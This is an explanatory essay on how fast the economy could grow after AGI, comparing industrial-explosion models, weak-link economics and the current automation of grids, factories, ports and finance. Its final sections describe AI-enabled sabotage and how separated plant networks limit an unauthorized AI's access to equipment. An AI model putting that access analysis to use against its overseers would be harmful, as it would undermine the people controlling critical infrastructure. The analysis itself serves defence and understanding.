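*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first doubling would take about five years if investors commit 13 per cent of output, about what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing. With only 0.1 per cent, it would take about twelve. This difference is small relative to the 130-fold difference in investment because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment, so a smaller start requires only a few extra doublings.

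The full version follows 71 industries and keeps consumption at its present level, so that nobody becomes poorer. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it is now so small compared with what the economy would need. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and expanding them takes a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the whole economy.

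| How much the equipment runs | Utilities double | Reach 4 times | Reach 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as today | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times assume that new equipment starts working as soon as somebody pays for it. Realistic delays raise the 2.4 years to about four, which gives Binder's headline forecast that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The forecast also assumes that equipment runs day and night. If it ran only as much as it does today, the first doubling would take more than 4.3 years with construction delays. With a one-year delay and 30 per cent of output going into growth, the first doubling would take nearly seven years even if equipment ran day and night.

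The model also includes an idealised planner who knows from the first day what to build. Real investors would hesitate, and there would be mistakes at the first automated building sites. But the world would probably have more robots by the time AGI arrived than it has now, which would shorten the wait. Binder mentions both effects but does not estimate their size.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that dismantling some of the United States' fixed assets and using the parts elsewhere would save a few months at most, even if nearly everything were reusable. The country has roughly $50 trillion in fixed assets, but much of that is housing, shops and hospitals, which are little help in making machine tools, and people are using most of the total.

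### Converting car factories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, expects existing factories to be more useful than that. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, he argued that robots need much the same parts and materials as cars, and that the world already makes millions of cars a year. A rich company with superintelligent AI would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them. The converted factories would make humanoid robots, mining machines, construction machines and autonomous vehicles, which would then build more factories.

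People would do much of the work at first. Kokotajlo imagines millions of them in special economic zones, many with no experience of building, while an AI watches through their phones and tells them which part goes where. This is Forethought's first stage, but with spending on a wartime scale. The precedent is American car makers' switch to making aircraft in the Second World War. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, might make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots instead.

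In AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, such zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligent AI appears. The scenario assumes that conversion goes about five times faster than in the war, which it calls a reasonable but very uncertain guess. It also argues that a robot economy could copy itself in under a year, because Tesla's Shanghai plant can produce 750,000 cars of about two tonnes each in a year, or 1.5 million tonnes, while the plant itself probably weighs well under a million tonnes.

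The comparison of weights is a poor guide to the doubling time, because nearly all of those 1.5 million tonnes reach the plant as steel, glass and finished parts made in other factories, and a car plant cannot assemble another car plant. Binder's tables account for this and still give a doubling time of about a year, so the figure may be right even though the argument from weight is wrong.

Tesla has since tried a conversion, ending production of two car models at Fremont, California, in May 2026 to make room for its Optimus humanoid. Crews removed the old line in 46 days, according to the Taiwanese news report *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). Robot production had begun by late October, and *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reported that customers might receive robots in 2027. Tesla took less than six months to go from the last of these cars to the first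 robots on the line, using ordinary human planning.

However, Tesla reused mostly the building. Workers took out the robot arms and conveyors, broke up the concrete pits beneath them and laid new reinforcing steel. 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026) reported that the new equipment included production lines from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other parts. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, warned that early output would be very slow because everything was new, and the robot has about 10,000 different parts. Tesla eventually aims to make a million robots a year at the site, as many as the hypothetical zones in AI 2027 make every month.

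Better planning could certainly shorten the slow start, but converting every car factory would not by itself bring Binder's first doubling much closer, because robots are never scarce in the transition model. There are more than 20 million of them by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. The delay comes from waiting for power stations.

### Hands and repairs

All these calculations assume robots that can replace manual workers. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots will not be able to do this. Brooks has built robots for decades. He co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

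Researchers have worked on robot hands for more than 65 years. Brooks writes that they have built many with jointed fingers, but none has shown much general dexterity or is strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Factory robots mostly grip with two parallel fingers or a suction cup. Humanoid companies now hope to solve the problem by training AI on videos of people using their hands. Brooks objects that video leaves out touch and force. Fortune (2025), reporting on his essay, noted that the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone.

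Brooks also responds to the point that AI learned speech and language from large amounts of data. He says engineers had spent decades finding out which features of a sound signal a listener needs, and the learning systems received signals that already had this structure, but nobody has done the same for touch. Robotics & Automation News (2025) quotes his conclusion that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data".

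Binder thinks robots shouldn't be judged against the human hand, because crude machines can do skilled work when a capable mind controls them. People farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, and operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. Engineers can also bolt some tools directly to a machine's arm, so it doesn't need to grip them. Binder estimates that only about a third of the necessary tasks require manual dexterity.

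Some recent evidence supports this. Brooks's essay cites fifteen household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as a test for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then posted a harder set, which robots had not managed when Binder wrote about it in 2026.

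Brooks makes a strong case against the claim that a humanoid will soon be able to step into any manual job and do it as a person would. His case is much weaker against Binder, who expects machines of many shapes working in factories laid out for them. Brooks also expects that the successful robots of fifteen years from now will not look like people. But Binder's approach would take time, and the first few years of growth would have to come largely from mines, plants and building sites designed for human hands. The prosthesis example is also less clear than it seems, because the wearer feels the pull of the cable through the shoulder.

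Binder accepts that installation and repair are harder than factory work. Breakdowns vary, and the faulty part is often in a cramped space where a mechanic works by feel. Binder replies that much of repair is diagnosis, which AGI could do. Machines could then swap out whole modules and leave the delicate work to a workshop elsewhere, as airlines already do, and designers could give new equipment fittings that a robot can connect. Human workers would do the rest. Binder also admits to not having examined construction work task by task, so this part of the argument rests on general plausibility.

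Where repair proved too difficult, owners could scrap the equipment and replace it. In the economy of machines and steel, whose numbers are invented, losing 30 per cent of machines each year instead of 10 would cut growth from 57 to 37 per cent. The economy would then take 2.2 years to double, which is a tolerable delay. If people also took half the new machines, though, growth would fall to about 3 per cent a year, roughly the pace of the world economy today. Poor repair and high consumption are therefore far more damaging together in this example than either is alone.

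### Whether anyone could refuse

Binder expects government regulation to slow the build-out but doubts that regulation could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories and profits would go to a neighbouring state. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from acquiring the technology, and the temptation to build would remain. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, a podcast from July 2026, Binder again argued that competition makes restraint unstable.

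Vasco Grilo, who shared the episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on an online forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because input-output tables can show that steel and electricity would not prevent annual doubling but contain no information about whether a county will approve a power line.

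The argument from competition is also stronger for large countries than for small ones. A self-sufficient robot economy needs hundreds of industries. A small country that welcomed the robots would have to import chips, machine tools and probably the AI itself, and its suppliers could refuse to sell. A refusal of this kind has already happened. Binder mentions that the US government briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

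Binder mainly claims that somebody would eventually agree, which is plausible given the rewards, but this does not show that they would agree at once. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But four years of hesitation would double the time between AGI's arrival and Binder's first doubling of electricity.

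## The view that steps still done by people would hold the pace down

Binder's annual doubling starts only once machines can do all the work. A third group of writers expects that to take a long time. Until then, they argue, the tasks that people still do will set the pace, however good AI becomes at the others. Economists call these tasks weak links because output depends on them and doing more of other tasks can't easily make up for a shortage.

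The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a car. Some of its parts could probably stand 300 miles an hour, but the others keep it from going that fast. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, uses the example of computers. People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

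American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, during which electric light, antibiotics and the internet came into use. Jones takes this as a warning that even a very important invention may only keep growth at its old rate.

### The weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model of the American economy. The draft of March 2026 makes these assumptions:

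- Production needs a fixed set of tasks, and every one of them is essential. Inventions supply new ways of doing an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor.
- Either people or machines can do a given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Once machines take over a task, people never take it back.
- Machines and people get better at different rates, which can also vary from task to task.
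- The tasks that firms automate next have, on average, higher labour costs than the other tasks people still do.
- The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1.

The elasticity, *e*, measures how far firms switch between tasks when prices change. If *e* is 0.2 and one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 2 per cent more of it relative to the other. When *e* is below 1, a task that keeps getting cheaper takes up a shrinking share of spending, and the scarce tasks take up more.

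### What unlimited software would be worth

With this model, one can work out how much the economy gains if AI makes one kind of task unlimited while the supply of everything else stays the same. Write *Y* for total output, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on for the amount of each task, and *a*₁, *a*₂ for their importance. The model combines them like this:

*Y*^(−*k*) = *a*₁*Y*₁^(−*k*) + *a*₂*Y*₂^(−*k*) + …, where *k* = (1 − *e*)/*e*

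Because the powers are negative, each term on the right works as a drag on output, and the drag shrinks as the task becomes more plentiful. In a competitive market, a task's share of total spending, *s*, equals its term's share of the sum. If the task becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero and the sum falls to (1 − *s*) of what it was. Solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1 − *s*)^(−*e*/(1 − *e*))

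| Share of output that becomes unlimited | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly, software) | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| One third | 1.11 times | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.78 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so at *e* = 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. The middle column also gives the ceiling from Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − *s*), with *s* as a share of spending instead of time.

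The third row covers nearly the whole dispute about growth. If AI could do half of what the economy pays for, without limit and at no cost, output would rise by 19 per cent or sixteenfold, depending on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The 19 per cent figure, which implies an elasticity of 0.2, appears in the version of Jones's essay published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026, according to Conversable Economist, whose author is the journal's managing editor. Jones and Tonetti's March draft used 0.3.

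Other people choose very different values. *Comment on Barnett 2025* examines an estimate of what would happen if the remote workforce grew a thousandfold. Output rises by a factor of 300 with an elasticity of 10, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 3 with an elasticity of 0.5. Barnett took the optimistic value from the pandemic, when people abruptly moved their work online. But a teacher who moves a class to video is still teaching the same class. The episode shows that many tasks can be done from home, but not that more remote work can replace a missing electrician.

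The evidence for a low elasticity is better, though indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how easily machines as a whole replace workers as a whole, which average 0.3 across many studies, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that these are upper limits on *e*, since these estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks. Computers' share of business income also suggests a low elasticity. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously over the same years, as one would expect if firms cannot use cheap computing in place of other things.

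The published range for the elasticity of substitution still allows very different outcomes. Making half the economy unlimited raises output by about 35 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 and fivefold at 0.7.

### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to ask how much of past American growth depended on automation. They look at total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers and equipment don't explain, which rose by 1.2 per cent a year in private business between 1950 and 2023.

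Handing a task to a machine adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while the worker improves little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving, but only at a fixed set of tasks that mattered less every year.

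To get these figures, they needed to estimate the share of tasks machines did in each decade. No statistical office publishes this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over roughly 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

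Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimate of the lead has also changed between drafts. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts it at 5 per cent a year. This uncertainty affects the forecasts that give dates, but not the arithmetic of weak links.

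### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti project the future with a feedback loop in which new ideas improve the machines, the machines take over more tasks, including research, and more ideas follow. They run the model twice, with different assumptions about how fast machines improve.

In the first run, machines keep improving at the average pace for private business since 1950. Growth rises slowly from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with steady growth.

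In the second run, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, growth keeps accelerating with no physical limit to stop it, and income in the equations becomes infinite before 2060. In a talk in May 2026, Jones gave a later version of this run in which growth reaches 13 per cent, by 2040 according to the blog Bayesian Investor.

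In each run, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If people permanently keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. In the slower run, though, these two cases look the same for 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti treat the two runs as extremes, with the truth between them. That range may be too narrow, because in both runs machines take over tasks at a smoothly rising rate. Neither run includes an AI that learns most remote jobs within a few years and then learns to control robots. The faster run is also odd as a forecast, because it begins with growth about twice as fast as America's long-run rate.

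An economy without human labour grows explosively in both the model and Binder's input-output tables, but the two differ on how long it will take to reach such an economy.

### Freed workers and other replies

Binder objects that the steps still done by people would not remain bottlenecks while so many workers replaced by AI were looking for work. If AI did nineteen of every twenty tasks, the workers it replaced could do the twentieth.

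This changes the result a lot, because the formula above keeps the number of people on each remaining task the same. Suppose instead that labour is the only input and that anybody can do any job. When AI takes over a share *s* of the work, each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers, which multiplies the formula's result by the same factor. With *e* at 0.2 and half of the work automated, output rises to 2.4 times its original level instead of 1.19 times. With 95% automated, it rises to about 42 times instead of about 2.1.

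Barnett's pessimistic range runs from 1.5 to 3 times for the same reason, since the higher figure assumes that more workers change jobs. The objection weakens Jones and Tonetti's simulations less, because they already move people onto the tasks that machines cannot do. It mainly shows that the 19 per cent figure is unsuitable as a forecast.

The freed workers would be less useful than the calculation assumes. A translator would need training to rewire a building, and a region with three cranes can't use thirty crews. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that automating part of a job can change the rest of it. The remaining tasks may grow to fill the time, or new ones may appear, and sometimes the job shrinks and employs fewer people. So the reply works best where the remaining task is easy to learn and needs little equipment. Forethought's plan to guide untrained workers by phone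 is an attempt to make more tasks like that.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of the past but finds little in it that is specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves all machines, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because that would be most profitable. This is a fair criticism, although companies have had the same incentive since 1950, and the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. The criticism would change the model's result only if AI made this kind of research much more productive than it was.

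Coey also suggests counting AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, whereas the model treats it as equipment that must compete with people task by task. Digital workers would directly ease the shortage of labour, but only for work they can do, so the bridge repair would still need a crew. Coey then proposes letting people and machines do a bottleneck task together, so that better AI makes an electrician faster without replacing them. That seems close to how people use AI today. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

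Bayesian Investor's objection is about timing. The blog expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, and says the elasticity will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The important date is when robots can do general work as well as a typical person, which the blog expects around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that they think people will keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

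The evidence for that date is thin. The blog relies on measurements by the research organisation METR, which show a rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and claims that the pattern extends to physical work. That claim is in dispute, as Brooks's doubts about robot hands show. But the blog also makes the good point that an economy can multiply its output of steel and electricity without automating kindergartens. Teachers would take up a growing share of spending, which would hold down the reported growth rate, but power stations would still be built. Jones and Tonetti's growth rates may therefore understate how fast AI could build things, even if their model is right.

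The economist Pascual Restrepo's model separates bottleneck work, which growth cannot do without, from other work. If AI can do any job given enough computing power, then as computing power grows it eventually becomes worthwhile to automate all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the rest. Once this has happened in science too, technology advances as fast as the supply of computing grows, even if the population shrinks. Growth is then steady rather than accelerating without limit. Restrepo's result makes it look unlikely that people would remain a bottleneck permanently, but it assumes AGI already exists, and the automation could take five years or fifty.

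### Adoption, chance and data

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar forecast without a growth model. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which moves only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. They use electricity as a precedent. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had rearranged whole factories around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades too, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

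*The real AI deploys itself* answers part of this objection, since AI consultants could do much of the reorganising that factory owners had to work out alone. But they would be less help to a hospital manager who already understands the new system and is afraid of being sued.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence would always help. They argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning errors due to chance that no reasoning can remove. In a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple tools. This argument is stronger for forecasting than for running infrastructure. Grid operators don't know what next week's wind will be, but they correct course every few minutes.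 An AI that watched more instruments and reacted sooner could do that better without being better at forecasting.

In a September 2026 essay, Smith asks why the world looks so ordinary when AI has become so capable. An AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, yet slightly more Americans drive long-distance trucks than a decade ago. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other friction. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, just as a nearly perfect sphere can't be made much rounder. Clifford Sosin, another writer Smith mentions, argues that reasoning only fills the gaps between known facts. It does this very well in mathematics, programming and most administrative work, where answers are easy to check, but it cannot supply new facts about a complicated world.

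Smith thinks that AGI is "certainly here". If he were right, the fact that the world has not changed would be strong evidence for weak links. But today's models still fall short of AGI in the sense that matters for economic forecasts, so the lack of change mostly reflects their limits and is weaker evidence about what AGI would do.

Some of the missing facts may come only from using AI. A driving system meets its rarest hazards after millions of miles, but companies and regulators let it drive those miles only gradually, as it proves safe on fewer of them. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars more than twenty years ago, in 2005, and Jones uses self-driving cars as the example of a slow transformation. Simulation helps, and every car in a fleet can learn from one car's mistake. Learning from use is also much quicker in office work, where a bad draft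 wastes only a few minutes. It is slowest in the places that matter most to this question, such as power stations and hospitals, because a system there cannot learn by failing.

A related obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without being able to write it down. The German company Zeiss makes very smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the mirrors are made. The skill consists of numerous small tricks spread among many employees. China's lead in refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another, rests on similar tricks developed over four decades.

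Noahpinion argues that unwritten know-how could give AI an advantage, even though AI can't read what nobody has written. A refiner could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, put sensors throughout the plant, and let AI look for small improvements to try. Much of the advantage would come from handling huge amounts of data quickly, so the AI would not need to be cleverer than a person. Noahpinion asks readers to imagine every company improving its processes five times faster, as an illustration rather than an estimate. The proposal is plausible for a company studying its own plant, but it would help a newcomer less, because the newcomer's workers don't yet know the tricks that the sensors would record. For any company, each trial would still take as long as the chemistry takes.

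### Amodei's middle estimate

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) takes a position between these writers and those who expect change within months. It imagines AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, running in millions of copies, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei then asks how much more such minds could achieve before something else held them up, and names five things that would:

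- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals age no faster because a scientist is clever.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and fears, and many shortcuts would harm somebody.
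- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Sosin describe most of these limits too, but Amodei expects several of them to loosen. An experiment that needs live animals today might later need only cells in a dish if somebody invents the right method, and AI could help to invent it. He expects bottlenecks to limit intelligence everywhere at first and then less over time, though some would always remain.

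Amodei predicts that powerful AI would make biology and medicine advance about ten times faster, fitting the progress of the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, a single project can go ten times faster only if AI removes at least nine tenths of its lead time, which sounds hard in a field where clinical trials last for years. Amodei answers that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect any effect, and that a much better drug would show its effect sooner. He also argues that progress in biology depends heavily on a few discoveries, such as gene editing, and that many copies of an AI could look for these at once. This second answer concerns the number of projects, which Amdahl's law does not limit. Neither answer shortens the wait to learn whether a treatment is still safe after ten years.

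The forecast is a considered guess by Amodei, who heads an AI company and is less confident outside biology. On economic development in poor countries, the essay says that human constraints and complexity matter more, so intelligence may achieve less. The tenfold figure also applies only once such AI exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines.

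### Slow benefits and fast harm

If weak links slow the transformation, people have more time to adjust. But Jones argues that an attacker has to break only one link in the chain to do harm, even though people have to strengthen nearly every link to get the benefits. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

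The same model that makes unlimited software look so unimpressive also shows how much its loss would cost. These figures take a sector with 2 per cent of output and leave everything else in place:

| What happens to the sector | Change in total output at *e* = 0.2 | Change at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes unlimited | +0.5% | +2% |
| It shrinks by half | −6% | −2% |
| It shrinks to a tenth | −73% | −15% |

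A lower elasticity makes the benefit smaller and the damage greater. Anyone who believes that weak links will keep growth modest therefore has more reason to worry about sabotage. Jones's slides for the May talk connect this to current systems, mentioning Anthropic's Mythos model and the automation of software engineering beside the warning that "harms can come quickly".

The table overstates the losses from a short attack because the model leaves out backups, spare stocks and the engineers who would start repairs within the hour. A one-day outage of a payment network costs far less than a year-long one. Attackers can also have weak links. Making a dangerous virus takes a laboratory, materials and skilled people, although software can carry out an attack on a bank's computers from start to finish.

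## How much of industry, logistics and finance software can operate today

Forecasts of change within months depend on AI being able to get much more out of machines and networks that software already controls. How much more it could get varies by sector and cannot be judged just by counting automated machines. A new operator may be unable to get control of a machine, or the machine may already run so near its limits that a more capable operator would add little.

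### Electricity grids

A grid has to generate as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. If generation falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency of the supply drops below its target, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in most other places. Control devices at the power stations react within seconds by letting more steam, gas or water into the turbines. A program called automatic generation control then corrects the remaining difference. Every few seconds it calculates one number for its part of the grid:

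error = (actual exports − planned exports) + *b* × (actual frequency − target frequency)

Here *b* is the number of megawatts the area must contribute to the wider grid for each hertz of deviation. Suppose an area planned to export 500 megawatts but is exporting 460, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and *b* is 1,000. The error is −40 − 20 = −60, so the program signals power stations to raise their output by 60 megawatts in total.

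Slower software chooses which stations to use. About every five minutes, a dispatch program in the big American power markets calculates the cheapest mix of stations that can meet demand without overloading a line. Control-room operators supervise both programs around the clock. They step in when equipment fails, decide when a line can come out of service for maintenance, and order utilities to cut customers off if supply runs short. Field crews do the physical work, such as replacing a transformer or clearing a fallen tree.

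Because so much of this is automated, there are few easy gains for AI in the minute-by-minute running of a grid. Dispatch programs already come close to the cheapest schedule for the forecasts they receive. An AI could improve the forecasts and check many more possible failures in advance, which might let operators run lines closer to their real limits. That could save a lot of money, but the doubling of electricity supply in Binder's forecast depends on building new power stations and lines.

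### Factories

The computer that controls machines on a factory floor is usually a programmable logic controller. It reads its sensors, runs a program an engineer has loaded, switches motors and valves accordingly, and starts again, often within a few hundredths of a second. A typical instruction is to start the conveyor when a box has arrived and the safety guard is shut. Industrial robots also follow loaded programs, but they have jointed arms that can make many different movements.

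The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, reports that the world had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier (IFR, 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year. At 9 per cent a year, the stock would double in about eight years.

China has about 2 million of these robots and installed 295,000 in 2024, 54 per cent of installations worldwide, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The United States installed 38,000 in 2025, more than a third of them in the car industry, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

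Robot density is the number of robots relative to the number of people in manufacturing. The latest figures are for 2024. The country figures come from The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026), and the regional figures come from IFR (2026).

| Place | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 8 |
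| Germany | 449 | 22 |
| Japan | 446 | 22 |
| Western Europe | 267 | 37 |
| North America | 204 | 49 |
| China | 166 | 60 |
| Asia | 131 | 76 |

China ranks low in robot density for a country with so many robots because it also has a huge manufacturing workforce, some of it in rural regions, as The Robot Report explains. IFR had placed China above Germany and Japan before it revised its numbers. Chinese factories were still adding robots during that time, so the change shows how much density depends on who counts as a manufacturing worker.

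Robot density is also a poor measure of what AI could do with the robots. It counts a robot that has welded the same seam for ten years the same as one that an engineer reprogrammed last week. In most places, people outnumber robots by so much that better control of the robots alone would leave most factory work unchanged.

A few plants run for long stretches with nobody inside. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has for years left lines that make robots and their parts running unattended for weeks at a time. Plants like this make a narrow range of products in large numbers, from parts that arrive in a known position. People still have to change the tooling for a new product and repair whatever breaks. The World Economic Forum's *Explore the future of industrial work* projects that machines will eventually lead 64 per cent of tasks in production and 44 per cent in supply chains, while people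 would lead or share the rest.

### Warehouses and ports

Amazon operates over a million robots. Many carry shelves or carts across the warehouse floor to people, who pick out and pack the items. Software plans the robots' routes, so better software can improve the whole fleet at once. Amazon said in 2025 that DeepFleet, a new AI model for coordinating the robots, would cut their travel time by 10 per cent.

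This comes close to directly testing what AI can add to existing machines, and the gain is useful but modest. The number of parcels might rise by less than 10 per cent, because a robot that arrives sooner may just wait longer for a person to unload it.

Other firms have far fewer such machines. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots worldwide in 2025. These robots do commercial jobs outside the production line, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics, according to IFR.

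Few container terminals are automated. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, counted about 50 automated terminals in 2021, with roughly 4 per cent of the world's container capacity. Ports have automated more terminals since then, particularly in China. At an automated terminal, a central program assigns each container a place, and driverless vehicles and cranes take it there. Dockworkers still fasten and release the fittings that hold containers together on a ship. People also operate or supervise many of the cranes that load and unload ships, sometimes from a desk in another building.

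The Forum found that automated terminals were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Operators save mainly on labour. An AI that took over a port's software might therefore make the port cheaper to run without moving many more containers, especially if the ships, trains and lorries arrived no faster.

### Finance

In finance, software can often complete the whole job. Trading programs choose when to buy and sell, split large orders into small ones and send them to exchanges, where other computers match buyers with sellers. In 2011 and 2012 one American broker, Knight Capital, accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Payments can be just as automatic, as with FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment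 service.

Settlement, the final exchange of shares for money, takes longer. In the United States it has taken one working day since May 2024, down from two. The computers could finish much sooner, but firms use the time to find the money, correct mismatched records and offset purchases against sales so that less money has to move. People deal with the exceptions, such as a trade that the two sides recorded differently or a payment that looks like fraud.

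An AI with a trading account could act within milliseconds, but many traders already do, so to profit it would have to predict prices better than they can. Its profits would come largely from other traders. The AI could spend them on factories or laboratory work, but the world would have no more steel or electricity until someone produced more.

### Why software control does not mean open access

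A new AI system could not simply log in to most of this equipment. Many power stations and factories keep their operational technology on a separate network with no direct path from the office computers. Some use devices that let measurements out but nothing in. Companies are slowly joining the two kinds of network. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists this merging among the year's trends, which suggests that it is far from finished.

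Connecting the networks lets an AI authorized by a plant's owners do more there, but it also removes a barrier to unauthorized AI. Owners who want both speed and safety have to decide which commands may be sent from outside and which require someone on site.

Connected controllers still differ because manufacturers use their own programming tools and message formats, and equipment can stay in service for decades. A capable AI could learn an old programming language quickly, but it would still need the password, the manufacturer's software and sometimes a person to plug in a cable. After a change, the owner may have to test the safety functions again.

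The programs themselves are often narrow. A welding robot's program may be little more than a list of positions and speeds, so an AI that could only start and stop it could not make the robot do anything new. To use the arm for other work, the AI would have to write a new program, and somebody would usually have to fit cameras, a different gripper and new holders for the parts. Binder explains that industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms, but engineers had to program every motion in advance because the arms could not see or think.

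This preparation, called integration, costs several times as much as the arm. Suppose the arm costs $50,000 and integration costs $150,000. A free arm would cut the total by a quarter, while an AI that did two thirds of the integration at no cost would cut it by half. The remaining third would be physical items, such as guards, grippers and conveyors. These figures are illustrative, but they show why robots can get cheaper for years without spreading to small factories, and why better AI might change that.

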